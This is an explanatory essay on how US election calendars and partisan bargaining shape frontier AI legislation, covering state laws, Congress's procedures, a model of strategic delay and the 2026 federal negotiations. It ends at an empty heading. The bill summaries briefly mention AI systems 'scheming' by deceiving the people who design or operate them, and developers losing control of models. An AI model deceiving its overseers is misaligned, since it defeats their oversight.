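# Election timing and the passage of frontier AI laws in the United States

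## Election calendars and the frontier AI bills so far

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The laws address severe harms, including many deaths, a crippling attack on infrastructure, or a developer losing control of its model. California enacted one in September 2025, and New York and Illinois did so within the following ten months. As of early December 2026, there was no federal frontier AI law, though members of Congress had written several bills.

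Much of the legislative calendar depends on elections. Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate in November of every even-numbered year, and a president every fourth year. California, New York and Illinois elect their governors at the midterms, the even-year elections between presidential ones, most recently on 3 November 2026. Legislators go home to campaign before these elections, and unfinished federal bills expire soon after them. It is debatable how much this explains the outcomes of the frontier bills, since the bills also differed in their requirements and their opponents.

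### Which bills count

A frontier AI bill can be recognised by the developers it covers and the harms it addresses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three state laws with a federal draft of June 2026, finds that all four define covered models in nearly the same way, as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The state laws also use annual revenue to identify "large" developers, who have heavier duties. The harm is "catastrophic risk", meaning certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage from the model. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the government within days.

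The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would regulate the same companies through a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The programme would cover every system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that did not take part could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Testers would look for incidents such as loss of control and "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving the people who design or operate it.

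Most AI bills in Congress are not about frontier AI. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes dozens of these other bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Other bills would make chatbots disclose to children that they are machines, or stop employers from relying mainly on software to make decisions about staff. These rules apply to uses of AI, whatever the size of the model, and the person harmed is usually identifiable.

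In August 2026, Steptoe listed only one statute as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, early in the same Congress in which every frontier bill stalled. One law is thin evidence, but it shows that the frontier bills did not stall because this Congress was unable to pass any AI law.

### From introduction to signature

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, the leadership of that member's chamber refers it to a committee. For example, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's copy of the bill's official history, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). House leadership referred it the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and also to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology for the parts in its field.

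Most bills never get out of committee. The chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber, and no rule obliges a chair to hold one. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, was pushing in August for a September markup (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan pressed the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill right after the summer break (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). LegiScan's copy of the bill's record from 9 September listed no action after the July referral.

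In the House, the majority party's leaders decide when a bill that has cleared committee goes to the floor, where it needs a simple majority to pass. Scheduling a vote can be harder than winning a majority. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

In the Senate, any senator can prolong debate on most bills, and ending it takes cloture, a vote of 60 of the 100 senators. The vote comes two days after senators file the motion, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. On a contested bill, the majority may have to go through this once to start debate and again to finish it. A minority can therefore take up a week or more of floor time on a single bill, even one that has the votes to pass. The minority can also block a bill that the House has already passed, as it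 did in September 2026 with a bill on the electricity costs of data centres, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

The one large exception to the Senate's 60-vote threshold is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by simple majority. In 2025, House Republicans used a reconciliation bill to carry a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was very unlikely to get 60 votes on its own. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

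The House and the Senate must next agree on identical text, either through a conference committee of members from both or by sending amendments back and forth. (Reporters also call this reconciling the bills, but it is unrelated to budget reconciliation.) A bill can wait a long time after passing only one chamber. In January 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but Steptoe's list still showed no House vote in August.

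The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither, it becomes law unless Congress has adjourned by then, in which case it fails. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

### Where a two-year Congress loses time

Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but committee votes and passage by one chamber do not carry over.

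A Congress lasts two years, but both chambers normally leave for most of August, and in an election year members also leave in the autumn to campaign. In mid-September 2026 the House was about to break for six weeks, until after Election Day. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled the House would do nothing on AI before then. A day later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". That left the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, when the most likely vehicle for an AI measure is a must-pass bill such as the annual defence authorisation.

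The FRONTIER Act faced nearly all of these timing problems. Obernolte and Trahan released its forerunner, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). They spent seven weeks collecting comments and reworking the parts on frontier models, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. When they introduced the resulting bill, 164 of the 119th Congress's 730 days were left and the August recess was about to begin. In the sponsors' announcement that day, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Subramanyam asked for a bill "that can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law".

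The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is a reason to doubt that the sponsors simply started too late. The two senators introduced it on 29 September 2025, with fifteen months of the Congress still to run. wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which reproduces the bill's history, lists its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that same day as the latest action. In September 2026 the senators were still writing to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. Despite the time available, no committee chair or leader was willing to take the bill up.

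### Unified and divided government

Government is unified when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and divided otherwise. Republicans had unified control in 2025 and 2026, which let them set the agenda. But they had 53 senators, seven short of the 60 needed for cloture, so an ordinary bill still needed Democratic votes.

Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 while President Trump stays in office, so a frontier bill that they favour could clear committee quickly and then be vetoed. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes divided government and expects the veto threat to push members who want heavy regulation towards lighter rules. The threat could as easily produce no law at all, if enough members would rather campaign on a veto than accept the lighter version.

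### Preemption, and why the states matter

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption, and Congress can choose how far it goes. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from adopting stricter rules, or a floor, which sets a minimum that states can add to. For example, the Great American AI Act draft would give developers 15 days in most cases to report safety incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The two states could keep their 72-hour deadline under a federal floor but not under a ceiling.

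Proposals for a federal ceiling on state AI laws narrowed quickly. The 2025 moratorium would have covered nearly all state regulation of AI models and systems, and its backers cut it from ten years to five before the Senate removed it. The June 2026 draft proposed three years of preemption, and only for state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Even so, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's criticism that the plan did too little against the dangers of advanced AI. According to Steptoe's summary, the FRONTIER Act of July would stop states only from adding new substantive duties on transparency about catastrophic risk. By December there were three frontier bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of them preempts stronger state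 laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), partly because Democrats led the work on all three. Obernolte had not formally joined the revision of his own bill.

As long as Congress enacts nothing, the state laws face no federal preemption and are the only statutes in the country written for frontier developers. They also affect conduct well beyond state borders, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and it would make little sense to write a safety framework for California and ignore it elsewhere. Federal drafters have also borrowed from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely tracks the California, New York and Illinois texts.

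Each state legislature has its own opening day and deadline for passing bills. Governors have from days to months to sign or veto a bill, depending on the state and the time of year. Some governors face term limits, while others can run again. None of the three legislatures that passed frontier AI laws has an equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote rule for ordinary bills. Democrats also held the governorship and both chambers in all three states when the laws passed, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the calendar from that of one-party control. The newest of the three laws is in Illinois, where the governor signed it in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that month.

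The table lists the main measures by date. Its last column gives the approximate number of months from that date to the next general election for the offices deciding on the measure. The table includes the two moratorium proposals, which are not frontier AI bills, because they would have blocked the states' frontier laws.

| Measure | Sponsor or other chief actor | Date and outcome | Months to next election |
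|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | State Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | 29 September 2024: Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it | 1 (legislature); 25 (governor's office) |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, in the budget bill | House Republicans; Sen. Ted Cruz (R) | 1 July 2025: Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | 16 |
| California SB 53 | State Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | 29 September 2025: Newsom signed it | 13 |
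| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | 29 September 2025: introduced; no committee vote followed | 13 |
| Federal moratorium, second attempt, in the defence bill | House Republican leaders | December 2025: negotiators left it out | 11 |
| New York RAISE Act | Assemblymember Alex Bores (D) and State Sen. Andrew Gounardes (D) | December 2025: Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it, six months after the legislature's vote | 10½ |
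| Great American AI Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | 4 June 2026: discussion draft; its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act | 5 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Gov. JB Pritzker (D) | July 2026: Pritzker signed it | 3 to 4 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | 23 July 2026: introduced; still in committee in September; Trahan had a revised version out by early December | 3 |

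## Why a party may refuse a deal before an election

A bill can fail even when both parties would prefer it to current law. Leaders of one party may think they can get a better version after the next election, or that the dispute will win them more votes than the law would. The political scientist John Gilmour called this behaviour "strategic disagreement" in his 1995 book of that name, and documented it across half a century of legislative history. If it is common, a frontier AI bill may stall in an election year even when its sponsors have found terms both parties could accept.

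### Keeping the issue instead of the law

Strategic disagreement means refusing the best available deal for political gain, while knowing that it would improve on current law. A majority party, a minority party or a president can do this because accepting the deal would make loyal supporters feel betrayed, take away a useful issue before the election, or make the rest of what they want harder to get later.

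Supporters have this much influence partly because they cannot see the negotiations. As Sarah Binder and Frances Lee explain in a chapter on Congress for an American Political Science Association task force on negotiation, constituents have to trust their representative's account of what was achievable. An activist or hardline colleague can always tell them that a tougher negotiator would have got more.

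Binder and Lee's main example is a tax dispute. The tax cuts that Congress passed in 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2012. John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, proposed making them permanent for everyone with a taxable income below $1 million, while President Obama wanted taxes to rise on income above $250,000. For anyone who wanted low taxes, Boehner's plan was much better than letting all the cuts expire. But a group of House Republicans would not vote for a plan that let anybody's taxes go up, so Boehner could not pass it. The White House and Senate leaders then worked out a deal without him. The House Republicans who refused were protecting their reputations as conservatives weeks after an election, so the pressure to refuse does not come only from the next general election.

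A party may also refuse a deal because it benefits from the dispute. In 2014 Senate Democrats forced a vote on raising the minimum wage and fell five votes short of ending the Republican filibuster. Roll Call's *Minimum Wage Vote Loss Gives Democrats Their Wedge Issue* (2014) described them as quite satisfied to have the campaign issue without the bill. A dispute can also help a party raise money. According to a history that Binder and Lee cite, the Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell had no interest in a bipartisan deal during the 2009–2010 negotiations over Wall Street regulation, and saw the Democrats' bill as a chance to raise campaign funds from the financial industry.

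Cases like these are hard to prove because a refusal is strategic only if an acceptable deal was on offer, and outsiders can seldom check that. The minimum-wage vote shows that Democrats liked the issue, but not that Republicans had offered them a smaller increase. Legislators negotiate in private and often disagree afterwards about what each side offered.

### Bargaining in front of voters

Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, added voters to a formal model of bargaining. Congress sends the president a bill, which the president can sign or veto but not amend. Congress and the president each know exactly what the other wants. Voters do not know what the president wants, so they learn about it from the bill and the president's decision. The president wants to look moderate to voters, and Congress wants the president to look extreme.

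Under these conditions, Congress sometimes writes a bill that it knows the president will veto, even though both would prefer a compromise to current law. The president would sign the compromise and appear moderate to voters. Vetoing a popular bill leaves the law unchanged and makes the president look extreme. The two sides fail to agree because they care how they look to voters, not because either has misjudged the other.

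Groseclose and McCarty tested the model's prediction that a president's approval falls after a veto. Using data from 1956 to 1992, they found that vetoing a major bill lowered approval by about two percentage points, roughly double the effect of a one-point drop in GDP. So Congress has something to gain from a veto, though this finding doesn't show that it passes bills in order to provoke one.

Gilmour took up that question in a later paper, *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*. The political scientist Charles Cameron had argued instead that Congress is unsure what the president will accept, asks for slightly too much, and tries again after the veto. For each vetoed bill, Gilmour checked what newspapers were reporting when Congress passed it. If reporters already knew that a veto was coming, Congress knew too, and Cameron's explanation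 would not fit.

Gilmour studied six Congresses between 1987 and 2001, all controlled by the party opposing the president. Reporters had called 30 of the vetoes sure, and the president had openly threatened another 17. Only 13 were uncertain. Excluding minor bills, 60% of the vetoed bills had no reasonable chance of becoming law. Gilmour judged that 28 of these, more than a third of the non-minor total, were attempts to embarrass the president on a popular subject such as family leave or the minimum wage. To check the reporters' reliability, he also examined 86 fairly important and contested bills that became law. Reporters had called none of them a sure veto, and only one had passed under a veto threat.

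Gilmour classified the bills himself, and deciding which ones were meant to embarrass the president takes some guesswork about motives. Some of the sure vetoes were of spending bills that Republican leaders wanted the president to sign. The sample also contains only vetoes, so it does not show how many disputes Congress and the president settled quietly.

Provoking a veto can also backfire. In the survey experiment *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?*, people were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure if they learned that Congress had provoked the veto, or if they knew more about politics. The tactic therefore works best on voters who are not following closely, and many voters probably don't closely follow a new and technical subject such as frontier AI.

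### Close competition for control

Parties have not always been this eager to fight. For decades after 1932, Democrats seemed almost certain to keep control of Congress. Republicans expected to stay in the minority, so they had to bargain with Democrats to influence bills. On the House Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, senior Republicans worked closely with Democratic chairs to get some of their preferences included.

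*Insecure Majorities* (Lee 2016) dates the change to 1980, when Republicans unexpectedly won the Senate along with the presidency. Senate Democrats, in the minority for the first time since the 1950s, began meeting regularly to find issues that would embarrass Republicans, and they forced votes that would split the chamber along party lines. In the House, Newt Gingrich and other Republicans saw that they might win a majority and pressed their colleagues to stop negotiating with Democrats. Junior Republicans tried to force votes on across-the-board spending cuts, while senior Republican appropriators pleaded with them not to wreck a cooperative committee. The junior members had a point, since voters had little reason to replace a majority that the minority kept voting with.

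Lee argues that the party out of power is the one that refuses a deal, because it might win control at the next election. By refusing, it keeps the chance to write the law itself and gives voters a clear contrast in the meantime. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy*, Lee described how such a party thinks: "Why compromise now if my party might win back power". A party with no prospect of winning power would not have this reason to refuse.

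The evidence is mostly historical, supplemented by interviews with congressional staff. The two parties also moved further apart ideologically after 1980, which would have made deals harder however close the elections were. But ideology does not explain why parties change position when they gain or lose power. For example, a party that attacks increases in the federal debt limit while out of power will support them once it has to govern.

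A more recent case, the 2024 Senate bill on border security, fits Lee's account. Most Republicans rejected it, and an editorial in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram suggested that some of them hoped to win large enough majorities in November to pass a bill they liked better. This was a guess about motives, and the editorial noted that some progressive Democrats had rejected the bill too. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers that November, so those who had hoped for this benefited from waiting.

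### A simple model of waiting

A small model can show how these motives combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a party out of power values laws on a scale from 0, for current law, to 100, for the law it would write alone. The majority offers it a deal shortly before an election. The party does better by waiting if

*qW* + (1 − *q*)*L* + *B* − *hD* > *a*

where

- *a* is the value of the deal on offer
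- *q* is the chance that the party wins control at the election
- *W* is the value of the deal it could get after winning, and *L* after losing
- *B* is the electoral gain from keeping the dispute open
- *h* is the chance that waiting allows a harm that the law would have prevented
- *D* is the cost of that harm to the party

Suppose a deal is worth 50 to a party now, 80 after a win and 30 after a loss. The party has an 80% chance of winning, and keeping the dispute open is worth 5. Before counting any harm, waiting is worth (0.8 × 80) + (0.2 × 30) + 5 = 75. That is 25 more than the deal now, so waiting is better unless the expected harm, *hD*, exceeds 25. The deal now is better if the chance of harm is above 25% for a harm of 100, or above 5% for a harm of 500.

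Ignoring harm, the party should wait if its chance of winning is above 30%. Compared with the deal, a win would leave it 30 points better off and a loss 20 points worse off. Those payoffs alone would put the threshold at 40%, but the electoral gain from the dispute lowers it to 30%. The table shows the advantage of waiting over the deal when the harm is valued at 100. Where the figure is negative, the party should take the deal.

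| Chance of winning | No chance of harm | 10% chance of harm | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| 80% | 25 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| 90% | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The chance of harm depends on the length of the delay. If Congress passes a law six months late, it will probably also take effect six months late. The relevant harms are those that would occur in the six months when the law would otherwise have been in effect, which may be a year or more away. A party can reasonably treat *h* as close to zero if it expects a short delay and sees no particular danger in that window, but not if it expects AI systems to become much more dangerous by then.

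### Why good odds are not enough

The model's biggest weakness is that the offer stays fixed at 50. The majority reads the same polls. If it expects to lose control, it should also expect a worse law after the election, so it should offer more now.

A good chance of winning the election raises the share a party will demand in a deal, but does not by itself prevent one. Suppose that blame and harm play no part and the parties are dividing 100 points, so that whatever one gains the other loses. With an 80% chance of winning, the party out of power expects 70 points from waiting, and the majority expects the remaining 30. An offer of 70 today would give each side what it expects from the election, so neither has a reason to refuse it.

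The two sides may disagree about the odds. Suppose the party out of power puts its chance of winning at 80%, while the majority puts it at 50%. The majority will then offer no more than 55, which is what it expects the other side to get after the election, while the party out of power holds out for 70. Lee told Fitch that most members of Congress stay hopeful and often think that better times for their party are coming soon. If both sides are hopeful, they will be furthest apart just before the vote. The result ends their disagreement about the odds, which is one reason to expect deals after an election that were impossible before it.

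But knowing who is stronger does not always produce a compromise. In *Agenda-Setter Power Dynamics* (2020), Bowen, Hwang and Krasa model bargaining in which one side makes proposals and can try to force its own version through if the other side rejects them. Both sides learn how strong the proposer is as the deadlock goes on. They compromise only when they believe its strength is in a middle range, and stay deadlocked when they think it is very strong or very weak. By analogy, an election could settle who wins and still leave the winner with no reason to compromise.

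Blame has a similar limit as an explanation. If the dispute gains the minority 5 points and loses the majority 5, the least the minority will accept rises from 70 to 75, and the majority should still agree to it. Blame prevents a deal only when both sides expect to gain from the dispute. If each expects to gain 5, one will accept no less than 75 and the other will offer no more than 65. This can happen when each side is pleasing different activists, or when both think they will win the public argument. Binder and Lee find that parties negotiate when they expect the public to blame them for failure, and may not negotiate at all when they expect to win the argument. In Groseclose and McCarty's model, the terms of the bill also affect what voters learn, so a generous offer can spoil the contrast that Congress was hoping for.

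Neither party can bind the next Congress. A deal would be easy if both expected the winner to rewrite the law anyway, because today's terms would matter little. It is harder when they fear opposite things. The majority may fear that the other side will take the concessions now and demand more after the election. The party out of power may fear, like the politicians Gilmour describes, that Congress will consider the subject closed. In an AI bill, for example, one party might accept new duties on developers in return for a federal ceiling on state laws, but it would have to worry that a later Congress would keep the duties and remove the ceiling.

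Waiting is less attractive when the president is from the other party, because the party could win Congress and still have its bill vetoed. In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the president would veto the better bill, leaving current law in place, which is worth 0 to the party. Waiting is then worth (0.8 × 0.5 × 80) + 6 + 5 = 43, which is less than the 50 on offer. The party should take the deal unless it values the open dispute, including a fight over a veto, at more than 12. The majority can make the same calculation, and it will probably offer less if the president is on its side. Congressional Democrats will face this problem with President Trump from January 2027.

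### When delay hurts both sides

A deal is easier to reach when delay would harm both parties. In the case where they agree about the odds, 70 is the only offer that suits both. If the expected harm from delay is 10 for each party, the party out of power will accept anything above 60, and the majority will offer up to 80. When they disagree about the odds, as above, the same harm turns the gap between 55 and 70 into a small overlap between 60 and 65. If delay would harm only the party out of power, that party would want at least 60 and the majority would still offer no more than 55, so there would be no overlap.

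Whether a party accepts a deal depends on how much refusing would hurt its politicians, which can be much less than it would hurt the public. Congress sometimes tries to make refusal more painful by setting itself a deadline with a penalty for missing it. Binder and Lee compare two cases. At the end of 2012, taxes on the middle class would have gone up if Congress had done nothing. Neither party wanted the blame, and they reached a deal. Congress had also arranged for automatic spending cuts if a special committee failed to agree on a budget plan in 2011. The committee failed and the cuts went ahead, because voters did not hold individual members responsible. Congress did act to avert cuts at the federal aviation agency after airline workers, passengers and shippers organised against them. A warning about catastrophic AI risk may therefore do little to bring the parties together unless members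 expect voters to blame them personally for the delay.

### Most major laws still pass with both parties' votes

Most laws are bipartisan, and there would be very few such laws if parties refused every deal before an election. Curry and Lee (2020), summarising their book *The Limits of Party* in *Unified or divided government?*, found that 90% of the laws enacted since 2010 on political scientist David Mayhew's list of landmark laws had the support of most minority-party members in at least one chamber. About 90% of all laws pass the House with a majority of each party in favour, and party-line laws are no more common than they were in the 1970s.

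Curry and Lee also tracked 265 policy goals that majority parties set themselves between 1985 and 2018. The majority got its way by overriding clear opposition from the minority on only 19 of them. Far more often it dropped the most contested parts of its proposal, or chose something popular in both parties from the start. Sometimes the parties traded, as in 2007, when Democrats won the first increase in the federal minimum wage in a decade by accepting tax breaks for small businesses that Republicans wanted. Democrats had used the minimum wage in 1989 to draw a veto from President George H. W. Bush, according to Gilmour's classification, and they used it again for the 2014 show vote. The 2007 law passed in the year after an election, and the 2014 vote came at the start of a campaign season. That fits the theory, but two votes are too few to show that timing made the difference.

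The 90% figures count only laws that passed, so parties may have refused many deals that the figures leave out. In Curry and Lee's study, majorities failed completely on a little under half of the goals, but the minority party was not always the cause. Majorities that controlled the presidency and both chambers repeatedly failed because their own members could not agree, as Democrats did on health care in 1993–1994 and on climate change in 2009–2010. A stalled bill is therefore weak evidence that the other party is holding out for a better deal.

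In their findings, the minority's leaders do have an important role. Both parties now have few centrists, and members tend to move in groups, so a majority that needs a few votes from the other party can seldom get only those few. It usually has to negotiate with the minority's leaders, and the result is either broad support or no law. Senate Republicans were in that position on every frontier AI bill in the 119th Congress because they needed Democratic votes for cloture. If Democratic leaders had chosen to wait, too few Democrats would probably have broken with them to pass a bill.

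## The 2026 federal negotiations before and after the midterms

If Democratic leaders were holding out for a better deal in 2026, they would turn down offers before November that they might have accepted in another year, and demand more if they won. If Republicans feared losing, they would improve their offers as the vote approached. Five federal proposals, dated from March to November, allow only a rough check of this because most of the bargaining took place in private.

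### The White House framework and the case for waiting

On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration released *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which made recommendations to Congress in seven policy areas. President Trump had ordered the work in December 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that these included laws on AI development.

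A news report of 26 March, reposted by Representative Ted Lieu's office under the heading *Tech* (2026), summarised the rest of the framework as four C's: children, creators, censorship, and communities that want a say over data centres. Catastrophic risk from frontier models was not among them. Democrats complained that the White House had also left out labour, education, privacy, transparency, redress for consumers and a serious role for the states. California and New York had already enacted frontier laws by then, and a Democrat who valued those laws could reasonably prefer no federal law to the framework.

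The same report raised the question of whether Democrats should wait until 2027, when they would have more leverage, if they expected to win at least the House in the midterms. Lieu, a California Democrat in the House leadership, had "made clear he thinks so". This is the closest thing in the public record to a leader endorsing delay on AI. It is a reporter's paraphrase, but Lieu's office posted it on his website, so it presumably did not object to the wording.

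Lieu's view mattered because he was helping to write the party's plan. In December 2025, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had set up a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Lieu as one of three co-chairs. The commission had all of 2026 to do its work, according to Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). The senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most AI bills in the House, joined as an ex officio co-chair.

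The March report also presented the opposite argument. Republicans wanted to stop the spread of state AI laws, and each new state law made that harder. AI companies and their political action committees knew this too. Republicans might therefore make offers in 2026 that they would not consider after losing the House, because they would then be more interested in making life difficult for the new majority. In the waiting model's terms, Democrats were likely to get an unusually good offer before the election and a worse deal than they imagined if they waited and won.

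Little time remained, since most legislating in an election year is over by August. EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) expected child safety and workforce measures to move faster than preemption, and said nothing was guaranteed to pass in a midterm year. By April the effort had stalled, according to Politico reporting summarised by Legis1 (2026), and even the president's allies doubted that a bipartisan deal was close. Lieu was already signalling opposition.

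None of this shows strategic disagreement yet, because for many Democrats the March offer was no better than current law.

### The June draft

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, released a more serious offer, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, the largest frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire a federally licensed outside organisation to verify twice a year that they were following those frameworks. Roll Call reported a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation. Days before the draft's release, President Trump had signed an executive order that made federal reviews of new frontier models voluntary.

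*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets out the trade. The draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois by making their main requirements national. It would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. States would keep their laws on how companies deploy and use AI, and general laws on matters such as civil rights and consumer privacy. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal rules alongside the Justice Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, would run the scheme with $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

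The distinction between federalising a law and preempting it was mostly a matter of presentation, and Roll Call noted that the text did not draw one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the preemption language could displace all three state frontier laws.

The bar on state laws and the federal centre's authority would both end after three years. Trahan's office said the expiry date was meant to force Congress to revisit the subject. The expiry date also addressed the fear that a later Congress would keep one half of the bargain and drop the other, since neither would last without a new vote.

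Within hours, the Democratic commission said in its *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The co-chairs added that many of the groups they had consulted did not consider it even a starting point for talks. Five days later, Lieu told reporters that the proposal would not work because it left out too many issues, and that the commission would produce its own framework "by the end of the year", according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026). That deadline suited anyone who wanted to negotiate after the midterms, but the commission had been on a year-long schedule since December 2025, before it had received any offer.

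The groups that Democrats listen to were angrier than Democratic leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan, whose district is there, to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the draft disastrous. The American Civil Liberties Union and unions representing teachers and flight attendants also opposed it. Binder and Lee describe this kind of pressure on negotiators from their own side.

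In a letter to congressional leaders, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than a hundred signatories disputed the line between developing a model and deploying it. They argued that if a state forbids an AI system to help users build a biological weapon, the developer can comply only by training the model differently, so almost any rule about how a model behaves could count as a rule about development. They also expected companies to use the bill's preemption clause in court against all sorts of state laws. They thought that many attorneys general would drop cases they could not afford to fight, so preemption would work even if the companies' legal argument was weak.

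The signatories liked parts of the draft, including its audit rules and the role for state attorneys general, but objected to having to accept a ban on state laws in return. They wanted federal minimum standards that states could add to. They would consider giving up state laws only in exchange for much stronger federal protections in every area affected.

Objections like these did not depend on the timing of the election. Many of the same opponents had defeated preemption in 2025, when the next federal election was more than a year away. If Democrats had refused the June draft only to gain leverage, their allies would have been less concerned about its contents.

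The draft faced obstacles besides the Democrats. The trade group NetChoice supported the effort in general but worried that the "aggressive auditing regime" would expose companies' trade secrets. Speaker Mike Johnson had not read the draft and promised only to act once there was consensus around a package. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft would not get out of committee, in part because some in the industry opposed it. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but recommended against passing it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

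### Senate Democrats and the surveillance law

Any AI bill also had to pass a Senate in which Democrats had become much more willing to block legislation. The clearest example came nine days after the June draft, when they let an important foreign surveillance authority expire to protest Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Congress had traditionally renewed the authority with votes from both parties. *Emboldened Senate Democrats block even bipartisan bills in hardball approach* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the episode as one of a series in which Democrats also forced government shutdowns, one lasting 43 days, and slowed the confirmation of Trump's nominees.

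The Democrats' tactics won them little in policy. In the long shutdown they demanded an extension of health insurance subsidies but did not get it, because a few moderate Democrats voted with Republicans to reopen the government. But the tactics pleased Democratic voters, many of whom had been furious a year earlier when Senate leader Chuck Schumer voted to keep the government open. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, admitted that letting the surveillance law lapse was dangerous but went ahead anyway. His party argued that Trump was to blame.

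So Democrats had an incentive to refuse in 2026, and an acknowledged security risk did not outweigh it. Little more can be concluded from the episode. The Democrats wanted Trump to withdraw an appointment, which he could have done that week, so they were not waiting for the election. The surveillance bill they blocked was also unusual, because blocking it ended a law already in force. Blocking a federal AI bill would leave the state laws in place, which most Democrats preferred to preemption anyway, so refusing on AI had fewer drawbacks for them than refusing on surveillance.

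### The FRONTIER Act

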